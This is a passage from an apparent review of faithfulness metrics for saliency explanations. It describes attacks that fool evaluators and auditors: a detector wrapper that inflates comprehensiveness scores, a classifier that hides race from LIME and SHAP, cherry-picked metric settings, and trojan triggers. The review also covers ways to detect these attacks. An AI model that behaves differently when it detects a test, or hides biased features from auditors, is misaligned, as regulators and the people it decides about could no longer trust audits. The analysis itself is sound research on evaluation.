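| Dataset | Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped | Detector accuracy (%) |
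|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 93.3 |
| Movies | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 91.2 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 93.7 |
| Movies | Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 85.0 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 91.8 |
| BoolQ | Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 99.3 |
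| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 99.8 |
| BoolQ | Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 92.2 |

On average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ, while sufficiency, which had less room to improve, rose by 0.05 and 0.20. On Movies, the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the selected words, and 77.7% confident when given only the remaining words.

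Random words scored higher with the wrapper than any real explanation method did without it. On BoolQ, their comprehensiveness was 0.65, compared with 0.09 for LIME, the best unmodified method. The wrapped scores also depend more on the detector than on the explanation. On BoolQ, the sum of the two scores was 0.75 for attention, 0.77 for random words, 0.98 for Integrated Gradients and 1.00 for LIME. The detectors' accuracy followed the same order.

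The random rows for the two datasets are identical, which looks like a copying error. The numbers cannot be right for Movies, because the paper's other figures imply that the classifier was about 99% confident on full Movies reviews. Sufficiency could therefore be at most about 0.01, not the reported 0.12. Without the random row, the average gains on Movies are 0.57 for comprehensiveness and only 0.01 for sufficiency.

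The appendix has a similar problem, since the scores for attention and gradients on FEVER repeat those on Evidence Inference. But the finding about random words does not depend on any of these rows. On MultiRC, where no scores are duplicated, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.10 to 0.75. The best unmodified method scored 0.31.

Detector accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8% across the five datasets. The detectors recognised full texts 99% of the time on average, so predictions hardly changed. The F1 score, which measures how well the classifier does its task, stayed the same on Movies and BoolQ but fell by up to 1.1 points on MultiRC and 1.5 on FEVER.

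The claim that the explanations also stay the same is safest for attention, which requires running the model only on the full text. Integrated Gradients also runs the model on a series of inputs between an uninformative baseline and the full text, and LIME runs it on partly hidden copies of the text. If an evaluator ran either method on the wrapped model, the detector might misclassify some of those inputs as shortened texts, which could change the explanation.

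### Hiding a feature from LIME and SHAP

An earlier attack used the same separation of inputs to make the explanation itself false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier. Regulators can run the classifier on records of their choice but cannot look inside it, so they use LIME or SHAP to find out which features it relies on.

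To explain a decision about a record, LIME adds random noise to each feature, and SHAP replaces some features with typical values from the data. Many of the altered records look unlike real ones, so a detector can recognise them. Write f for the discriminatory classifier and ψ for a harmless one. The company deploys

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real people therefore get discriminatory decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly observe the harmless classifier.

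One of the three datasets was COMPAS, which holds records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The discriminatory classifier for this dataset predicted reoffending from race alone, and the harmless one used an invented feature unrelated to race. For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and the invented feature a weight of 0 before the attack. After the attack, the weights were 0 for race and 0.42 for the invented feature.

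The table shows how often the attack moved the top rank from the sensitive feature to the harmless one and how often the deployed classifier still agreed with the discriminatory classifier on real records.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Top rank moved, LIME (%) | Top rank moved, SHAP (%) | Agreement, LIME attack (%) | Agreement, SHAP attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100 | 84 | 100 | 91 |
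| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German Credit | Gender | 91 | 85 | 100 | 80 |

The attack on LIME was nearly perfect, but in the attack on SHAP, the deployed classifier's predictions differed from the discriminatory classifier's for a quarter of the real communities in Communities and Crime. SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless classifier combined two invented features. The attack then removed the sensitive feature from first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues explain that SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

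Slack and colleagues mislead people who read the explanation, while Hsia and colleagues leave the explanation unchanged and mislead people who read its score. One model could probably mislead both groups. If an evaluator tested LIME's false explanation by replacing the invented feature, the detector might send the altered record to the harmless classifier. That classifier's decision does depend on the invented feature, so the score would support the false explanation.

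### Training a model on insertion and deletion

A developer can also improve the scores openly, by making them part of the model's training. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2023) does this for image classifiers. It trains the classifier and keeps the explanation method fixed, whereas AHA trains a network to produce maps for a fixed classifier.

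At each training step, Grad-CAM or LIME produces a map for the current classifier. The training then minimises

loss = classification error − λ × average log p(top regions only) − λ × average log [p(full image) / p(top regions removed)]

Here p is the probability of the correct class, the averages run over different numbers of regions, and λ sets the strength of the two added terms. The middle term rewards confidence when only the top-ranked regions are visible, as insertion does. The last term rewards a large fall in confidence when those regions are hidden, as deletion does. As with AHA, regions can be partly visible during training. A small penalty also applies to very large map values.

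On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8% of the images, compared with 34.6% after ordinary extra training. Both got worse for 6.9%, down from 11.1% with ordinary extra training. With the right settings, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training when the added terms covered the top 50% of the pixels, but it fell when they covered only the top 30%. Yoshikawa and Iwata explain that the 30% limit forced the classifier to predict from too little of the image.

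#### Better explanations or only better scores

Suppose a classifier recognises trucks by the cab, the wheels and the road, but Grad-CAM marks only the cab. The new training might make the classifier rely on the cab alone, even in full photos. Grad-CAM's map would then be more faithful to the retrained classifier, but it would still be a poor account of the original.

Alternatively, the classifier might keep using the wheels and the road in full photos, but learn to output "truck" for any cab on a blank background and to lower its confidence whenever the cab is missing. The insertion and deletion scores would improve just as much, but the map would still leave out evidence that the classifier uses.

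Yoshikawa and Iwata offer some evidence for a real improvement. They hid four random regions at a time and measured how well the sum of those regions' map values predicted the fall in the model's confidence. This correlation improved on both image datasets, although the training did not optimise it. Because the regions are random, the test also includes regions that the map ranks low, such as the wheels. But it measures only the model's responses to partly hidden images, and the training had changed those responses.

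They also argue that the other classifiers in the comparison should benefit from being unfamiliar with masked images, since a classifier that is easily disrupted by missing pixels will change its prediction whichever pixels are removed. This holds for deletion, where a quick fall in confidence earns a better score. For insertion, unfamiliarity is a disadvantage, because the same classifier's confidence would stay low until most of the image was restored.

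*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a training requirement in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on, or regularised for, the resulting inputs. Yoshikawa and Iwata's classifier meets the training requirement. Under a literal reading, the wrapper meets it too, because its detector was trained on exactly the shortened texts used in the test. The requirement therefore helps only if the set also includes changes that the developer did not prepare the model for.

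Even developers who don't train on a score can mistake a change in the model for a better explanation. *Smaller is Better* (2025) reports that pruning traffic-sign classifiers (removing part of the network) makes their explanations more faithful. The pruned models' accuracy fell most steeply on the faithfulness test, and the paper concludes that they rely on fewer, more essential features. That may be right, but pruned models could also be more fragile when any part of the image is missing. Removing random pixels from the images given to both pruned and unpruned models would help distinguish these possibilities.

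Comparing a specially trained model with one given ordinary extra training shows whether any further training would have helped as much. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison. Training language models with 13 billion parameters on constructed explanations of their own predictions raised faithfulness scores by 0.094 to 0.292. Training on the correct answers alone often raised the scores by less than 0.01, or lowered them.

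### Is the wrapped model simply a different model?

A defender of the metrics could say that Hsia and colleagues built a new model and that the scores describe it correctly. The wrapped model's confidence does drop sharply when the selected words are removed.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument about a different test. Some researchers change a text slightly, find that the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes, and conclude that the explanation method is unreliable. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have reached the same prediction by different reasoning, in which case the explanation should change. Matching predictions are weak evidence of matching reasoning, since a model choosing between two labels at random would give the same prediction half the time.

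This reply is persuasive when a developer retrains the whole model, because the new model may process every input differently. It is much less persuasive for the wrapper. When the detector recognises a full text, the original classifier processes that text exactly as before. An attention-based explanation of the classifier's prediction is therefore no more accurate than it was, although its comprehensiveness on Movies has risen from 0.18 to 0.89.

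Every output depends on the detector's decision, so the defender could argue that the detector is part of the model. A faithful explanation would then have to include the detector, and a list of words from a film review does not. The result for random words is just as hard to defend, because a detector trained on random selections lowers the confidence for many different sets of missing words. The drop therefore does not show that one set mattered more than another.

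The scores therefore measure the model's behaviour on shortened texts correctly, but they do not show what produced its prediction on the full text. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still treats higher comprehensiveness as greater faithfulness. That is reasonable only if the model processes shortened texts much as it processes full ones.

### Who could exploit this, and what would reveal it

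Only someone who controls the model can use the wrapper, so a benchmark for new saliency methods can block the attack by testing them on a fixed public classifier. The attack is still possible in comparisons between models and in audits where a company supplies its own model. The attacker also has to know roughly how the evaluator will select and remove words, because each detector is trained for one saliency method. Masked training does not prevent the attack in these settings because the attacker does the training.

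Hsia and colleagues describe a worst case in which a company uses a fake saliency method that hides its model's biases and still earns high faithfulness scores. How an evaluator could expose this depends on what they can access.

An evaluator who has only the published scores can only look for totals that seem too good. On Movies and BoolQ, the sum of the two scores was at most 0.37 for unmodified models and at least 0.74 for wrapped ones. A careful attacker could avoid suspicion by raising the scores less.

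An evaluator who can run the model has better options. Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail if the altered inputs look like ordinary ones, so the evaluator could replace the selected words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them. The evaluator could also remove an unannounced share of the words. A sharp drop in the score under these changes would suggest that the model was prepared for one particular test, although changing the test can also lower the score of a model that wasn't.

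*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) introduces a check for the attack on LIME and SHAP. The auditor needs their own real records and the model's decisions, but not its probabilities. For each record, the check compares the model's decision with its decisions on the most similar real records. If these disagree much more often for records that LIME or SHAP generates than for real ones, the model is probably treating the two kinds of record differently.

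With a suitable threshold, the check detected every attack on the same three datasets without a false alarm. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked for SHAP, but only those from 0.11 to 0.12 worked for LIME. An auditor would have to choose one without knowing which models were adversarial. When Carmichael and Scheirer also discarded the suspicious generated records and drew new ones, the explanations for COMPAS again showed the influence of race. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

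An evaluator with access to the code and weights can easily find the original wrapper, because its detector is a separate network, and can then switch the detector off and repeat the test. But an attacker could train a single network to imitate the wrapped model, with no separate detector to find. The evaluator would then have to compare the network's internal activity on full and shortened texts, as Zhang and McMillan did for images, and decide how much difference is normal for a model that has not been manipulated.

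## How the choice of metric and settings decides which method wins

An evaluator can change which method wins without altering the maps or the model. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored three attribution methods twice on MNIST digits, changing only the fill. Lower scores are better. LRP passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels, Saliency uses plain gradients, and Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values from partly hidden copies of the image.

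| Method | Noise fill | Blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP comes last with noise and first with blur. Researchers commonly use both fills, so neither result would look suspicious in a paper.

### What each setting does

Perturbation-based metrics have at least three settings, and nobody can check which values are right, because there are no correct maps to compare the results with. Each setting affects the scores in its own way:

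- Fill: Blur tends to raise both insertion and deletion scores. On digits with a black background, a black fill changes nothing when the evaluator removes a background pixel, so the score misses evidence such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.
- Step size: Removing only a few pixels at a time can act like an adversarial attack. Large steps pull the scores of all methods together, because the first and last images, which no map can affect, make up 40% of a five-image average but only 2% of a 101-image one.
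- Removal order: Removing the highest-ranked parts first favours maps that put vital evidence at the top. Removing the lowest-ranked parts first favours maps that correctly identify what the model can do without.
- Class: If any change of prediction counts as a success, a map gets credit for damage that merely confuses the model. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes scores for maps that explain why the model chose one class over another. A map that marks fur might do well on an ordinary test for "husky" but badly on a test of "husky" against "malamute".
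- Images: Photos that the model classifies confidently give every map more confidence to lose, and they put methods that also mark evidence against the class at a disadvantage in some tests.
- Summary: The area under the curve rewards the right order of pixels. A correlation between the map's values and the changes in output also rewards values of the right size.

The evaluator also decides whether to record the probability or the raw class score (the logit). Probability barely changes while the model is very confident, so a method scored on probability gets little credit for early drops in the logit that leave the model confident.

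Suppose four patches add 9, 8, 2 and 1 points to the raw score for "dog", and the other 999 classes stay at 0. One map ranks the patches in the order 9, 2, 1, 8, so removing them in turn gives raw scores of 20, 11, 9, 8 and 0. Another ranks them 2, 8, 9, 1, which gives 20, 18, 10, 1 and 0. Lower averages are better, so the first map wins on raw score, 9.6 against 9.8. But the second clearly wins on average probability, 0.59 against 0.72, because the probability of "dog" is still 75% at a raw score of 8 and almost zero at 1.

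### Do the scores give consistent rankings?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) varied the fill and the removal order on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, and averaged the fall in the network's confidence. A method scores well if confidence falls a lot when its highest-ranked pixels are removed first, or only a little when its lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. They tested four attribution methods and an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

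When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient × input (each pixel's gradient times its value) did best with the average colour as the fill, but SHAP did best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, both fills gave the same ranking of methods, which was the opposite of the ranking from the other order. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, did best, and gradient × input came last.

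Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. Edge-like maps rank flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing a flat area with the average colour removes little information. SHAP and gradient × input give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, and the test removes those pixels first. On 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so removing them could hardly raise its confidence. Both methods did worse than random removal on the full set, but better on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%. An evaluator could therefore make them look better or worse than random removal by choosing the images.

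To find out whether a metric ranks the methods in the same way on every image, they computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the methods rank the same on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for replacing 100 pixels with the average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. Leaving out the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on this test, reduced alpha to 0.37, and switching to random colours reduced it further to 0.13. Adding an obviously bad method to a comparison can therefore make the metric look more consistent.

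Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between images. If SHAP explains some predictions better and gradient × input explains others better, an accurate metric should rank them differently from image to image. The averages over 10,000 images were precise for any one choice of settings, so the low alphas are stronger evidence against using a score to judge a single map than against comparing averages.

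Scores for the same method also disagreed across metrics. For SHAP, the falls in confidence under the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. One fall should be large and the other small, so SHAP tended to do worst in one order on the images where it did best in the other. Perhaps the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed first. Tomsett and colleagues used one small network and present the results as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a general finding.

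In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) examined the insertion and deletion metrics on photos of birds. They rescaled a Score-CAM map in several ways without changing the ranking of its pixels. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to tightly focused, but all had the same insertion and deletion scores.

They also plotted ResNet-50's internal representations of masked and ordinary photos. Masking 40% of a photo was enough to move its representation far from those of ordinary photos, while blurring moved it less. The plot is only rough evidence of how unfamiliar the images were, because compressing many dimensions into two can distort distances.

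Gomez and colleagues added two metrics that take the map's values into account. Sparsity is the map's highest value divided by its average, so higher sparsity means a more focused map. Deletion correlation compares each region's value with the fall in confidence when that region is removed. The table shows their results for five methods on ResNet-50. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion and deletion correlation.

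| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion correlation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 5.28 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 8.54 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 6.63 |

Each of the four metrics ranks a different method first, so the designers of four of these five methods could each report a win. Sparsity is especially easy to game because computing it doesn't require running the model. The rescaling that left insertion and deletion unchanged raises it. Gomez and colleagues intended sparsity only as a supplement to the other scores.

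### Choosing settings to make one method win

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of settings as an attack on the evaluation. The attacker first lists the settings that other researchers already use, so that none would look odd, and then searches the list. In intra-manipulation, the search looks for the setting that gives one method its best score. In inter-manipulation, it also tries to make the rivals look bad. For a score where lower is better, it maximises

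advantage = sum of the rivals' scores − score of the preferred method

In the MNIST example, LRP's advantage is 18.98 with noise (20.23 + 23.94 − 25.19) and 28.52 with blur, so someone promoting LRP would choose blur. Saliency's advantage is 28.90 with noise and 21.22 with blur, so someone promoting Saliency would choose noise. Neither fill ranks Kernel SHAP first, but a longer list would give an attacker more options to try. Four settings with three common options each allow 81 different evaluations.

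Wickstrøm and colleagues report large changes in outcome across several datasets, models and attribution methods. They note that metrics checking whether a map falls inside a marked region are harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. But these metrics test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

The proposed safeguard, the Mean Resilience Rank, ranks methods across many settings instead of one. To illustrate with the MNIST example, Saliency ranks first and second, for an average of 1.5, while LRP averages 2 and Kernel SHAP 2.5. Averaging prevents someone who favors LRP from making it come first by reporting only the blurred fill.

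The remaining weakness is that the result depends on which settings are included. Adding two more strengths of blur that gave the same ranking as the first would improve LRP's average rank to 1.5 and worsen Saliency's to 1.75. An evaluator would need to choose the settings before seeing any results and avoid counting near-identical ones as independent tests. An average can also hide a real difference between settings, for instance if one fill suits the data and another destroys the images.

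### Tiny changes in place of removal

Much of the trouble with settings arises because removing parts of an image creates inputs unfamiliar to the model. ROAD's imputation makes the filled areas look more natural, and two later metrics avoid plain removal.

*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* changes every colour value in the image by a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each value, it computes the gradient g of the classification error and then sets

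new value = old value + sign(g)

This is a very weak adversarial attack that people cannot see but that often lowers the network's confidence. The evaluator then undoes the changes, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and records the probability of the class. If the map is good, the probability should recover quickly.

The paper tested this metric with 14 attribution methods, five convolutional networks and three image collections. It also included two baselines that should do worst, random noise and an edge detector. The table shows how often each baseline ranked where expected in the 15 combinations of network and collection, and how well the 15 rankings agreed on average, where 1 is perfect agreement.

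| Metric | Noise last | Edge detector second to last | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, black fill | 11 | 4 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, blurred fill | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Tiny changes | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |

The baseline results are impressive, especially random noise getting a better average deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310). Agreement improved only slightly over insertion with blur. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7% of steps, compared with 64.8 to 67.1% for the other metrics. This suggests that the images stay familiar to the network, but it doesn't show that the metric ranks maps correctly.

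The metric ranked SmoothGrad first and plain gradients second, and the paper concludes that SmoothGrad is the best method available. With blurred insertion, SmoothGrad came twelfth of the 14 methods and plain gradients came last. The way the metric works largely explains this. A very small change raises the error by roughly the sum of |g| over all values, where g is the gradient for each value, and undoing the change to one value removes about |g| of that rise. Restoring the values with the largest |g| first is therefore close to the best possible order. A gradient map provides that order, so gradients nearly solve the metric, in Zhou and Shah's terms.

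A designer could game this metric by submitting the gradient map, whether or not it explains the prediction. Suppose a dog's face makes the network so confident that tiny changes to the face barely affect the output. The gradients there would be close to zero, so the metric would give a better score to a map that ranked the face low, even though removing the face would change the prediction. The metric measures which pixels affect the output under small changes to the original image, and these can differ from the pixels that supported the prediction.

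The paper also suggests using the metric to choose SmoothGrad's noise level. In its example, choosing by the metric gave the map that looked best to people, while choosing by deletion gave one with a visible grid pattern. Anyone who tunes a method this way and then reports its score on the same metric is reporting a score they optimized for.

### Painting in another class

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) fills the region that a saliency method marks as important with realistic content. It prompts Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class and uses it to repaint the top-ranked 10 to 50% of the image, in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. If a photo's top two classes are "husky" and "wolf", painting a wolf over the evidence for "husky" should change the prediction to "wolf". A change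 to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count.

If the prediction does change to the second class, the evaluator weights the result by how well the method's own maps account for the change. Write M for the repainted patches, T for the top patches of the method's map for the second class on the original image, and T′ for the same on the repainted image:

weight = share of T′ that lies in M or T

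The metric's main test was how clearly it separates real attribution methods from random maps. The table gives the average distance on a rescaled range, where higher is better.

| Metric | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

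Repainting separated them best on the three convolutional networks, but the weight probably causes part of the gap. If the evaluator draws a new random map each time, the expected weight is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the share of the image repainted. The expected weight is only 0.19 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%. It therefore lowers the scores of random maps for being inconsistent, even when they cause the right change in prediction.

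A method that always marks the same central patches has the opposite advantage, because M, T and T′ are identical and the weight is always 1. Painting a wolf in the middle of a photo will often make the classifier predict "wolf", so this uninformative map could score well. Comparison with random maps would not reveal the problem, but a fixed central map would be an easy control to add.

The generator can also change the prediction by adding evidence for the new class without removing evidence for the old one. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object. The same could happen with a smaller region of background, especially one large enough to hold a whole object. This favours compact maps over scattered ones.

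SmoothGrad's rank depends heavily on how a metric tries to avoid unfamiliar images. On the convolutional networks, deletion, blur and average colour ranked it first, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because its scattered maps created unfamiliar images. But the metric that uses tiny changes also avoids such images, and it still ranks SmoothGrad first. The two metrics disagree partly because the tiny-change metric favours gradients, while repainting works with whole patches.

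In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses on images where repainting and an older metric ranked different maps highest. They overwhelmingly chose the map that repainting ranked highest. Participants who see only the photo, the prediction and the maps can judge plausibility but not faithfulness, although Cohen and colleagues take the result as evidence of both.

Repainting also limits the test to images whose second-ranked class the generator can draw recognisably, which left 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG. The ranking therefore doesn't cover photos whose second-ranked class is too obscure or fine-grained for the generator.

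### Metrics that reverse each other's rankings

Better fills cannot remove all disagreement, because some metrics test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity treats a map's values as predictions of how much the output will fall when the evaluator changes the input:

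infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

Lower is better. In the counterexample, a model scores 20 when all four features are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, removing only feature 2 lowers it by 3, removing only feature 3 by 2, and removing only feature 4 by 1. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2, 7 with only features 2 and 3, 6 with only features 3 and 4, and 5 with only features 1 and 4. Adding a feature never lowers the score.

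In this example, the evaluator compares three maps. It uses each map's two highest-ranked features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and removes only single features to compute infidelity.

| Map values for features 1 to 4 | Selected features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 − 20 = −19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 − 20 = −13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
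| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 − 20 = −14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

The first map wins on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the two features it selects are almost useless without the others. The third ranks feature 1 next to last, although removing that feature causes a larger fall than removing any other single feature. It still wins on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 together leaves a score of only 1.

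Neither the fill nor measurement error explains the reversal in this counterexample. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but leaves open what the explanation means. Selecting two words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. If so, the low agreement that Tomsett and colleagues found between metrics need not mean that any one of them is a bad measure. The counterexample shows that no general rule excludes such reversals, but not how often real models produce them.

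### Reasons for refusing credit

If metrics test different claims, an evaluator has to decide which claim matters for the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues work through this decision for credit refusals in the United States, where a lender must tell the applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The notice's purposes include discouraging discrimination and helping applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

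Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons for decisions made by complex models. Their procedure compares a loan applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It uses the same game-theoretic rule as SHAP to divide the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, then names the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile has the same role as the fill in an image test. If the applicant and the reference have the same value for a factor, that factor gets no share of the difference, so a lender free to choose the reference could keep an awkward factor out of the notice. The Wells Fargo researchers used a favourable profile in their illustration, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

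Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, not far above it, because the notice should explain what kept the applicant from qualifying. One method in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

The law is less helpful when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The game-theoretic rule gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice listing two reasons would include late payments and enquiries.

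Correcting either of the first two factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor listed in the notice would. If the applicant needed to lower the score by 3.5 points, correcting a mistake in the record of credit use would be enough, but fixing the late payments alone would not. The applicant would have no reason, based on the notice, to check the record of credit use.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would get any credit. Similarly, hiding one of two dogs leaves the prediction of "dog" unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement for the bank's rule, but conclude that anyone who uses the rule must justify using shares of a joint effect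 to choose which reasons an applicant sees.

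## Testing metrics on models whose evidence is known

Researchers can work around the lack of correct maps by building a model whose evidence they have chosen. They make training data in which a known feature decides the label, train a model on it, and confirm on new inputs that changing the feature changes the prediction. An accurate map should then mark that feature. Schinagl and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they added a white circle to photos of sunglasses.

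The same approach can test a metric. Given a true and a false explanation of the same prediction, a good metric should give the true one a better score.

### Synthetic images with known rules

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, generated black images of 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4. They trained networks on seven different labelling rules. Under a simple rule, the label depends on one object, such as whether the large box is present. One of the complex rules works like this:

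- If the large box is present, the label is 1 with the small box and 0 without it.
- If the large box is absent, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

The researchers tested each network on every combination of objects that its rule covered. Some combinations differed in only one object, so these tests confirmed which objects the network responded to. They then measured what share of a saliency map's total value fell on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success.

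Under the simple rules, most attribution methods passed on average, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not. Under the five complex rules, every method's average dropped. With the rule above, most methods succeeded on images that had the small box but not the large one, and all failed when the large box was present. Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object whatever the rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

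Object size may explain some of these failures. The large box has 100 pixels and the small one 16, so a map that gave all these pixels the same value would put 86% of its total on the large box. It would pass when only the large box mattered and fail when only the small one did. But Kim and colleagues found the same general pattern when they measured the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the relevant objects.

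The known answer is also incomplete. When the large box appears alone, the complex rule gives 0 because the small box is missing, and no map can mark a missing box. The benchmark's correct map marks only the large box.

### Hidden triggers

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) used networks with trojans. Whoever trains such a network can teach it to output a chosen class whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. The trigger's position in a test image then serves as the known answer.

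One study compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. It measured error as the average difference per pixel between the map, with values from −1 to 1, and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except one, a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, lost to the blank map almost every time.

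The blank map is hard to beat on this measure when the trigger is small. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the image. The blank map has an error of 0.01. A map with the value 1 on the whole trigger and 0.02 everywhere else has an error of 0.0198, almost twice as high, even though anyone looking at it would spot the trigger. But a map that marks a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else beats the blank map. Scoring worse than the blank map therefore shows that a map contains a lot of stray values, not that it fails to highlight the trigger. Comparing the map's average value on the trigger with its average elsewhere would test more directly whether it highlights the trigger.

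### Birds with removable parts

Deleting a beak from a photo leaves a hole. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by rendering artificial birds, so the same scene can be produced without the beak. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that an incomplete bird is not an out-of-distribution input.

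Two of the tests resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the first, the evaluator keeps only the parts that a map marks as important and counts how often the prediction stays the same. In the second, the evaluator removes those parts and counts how often the prediction changes. In another test, the evaluator removes one part at a time and correlates the drops in the class score with the map's ranking of the parts. The table converts the published scores for this test into ordinary rank correlations, where 0 means no relation. It compares RISE with a version of Integrated Gradients that uses absolute values.

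| Network | Method | Prediction kept with marked parts (%) | Prediction changed without them (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Integrated Gradients | 99 | 97 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | RISE | 73 | 70 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 97 | 91 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 75 | 74 | 0.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 98 | 95 | 0.26 |
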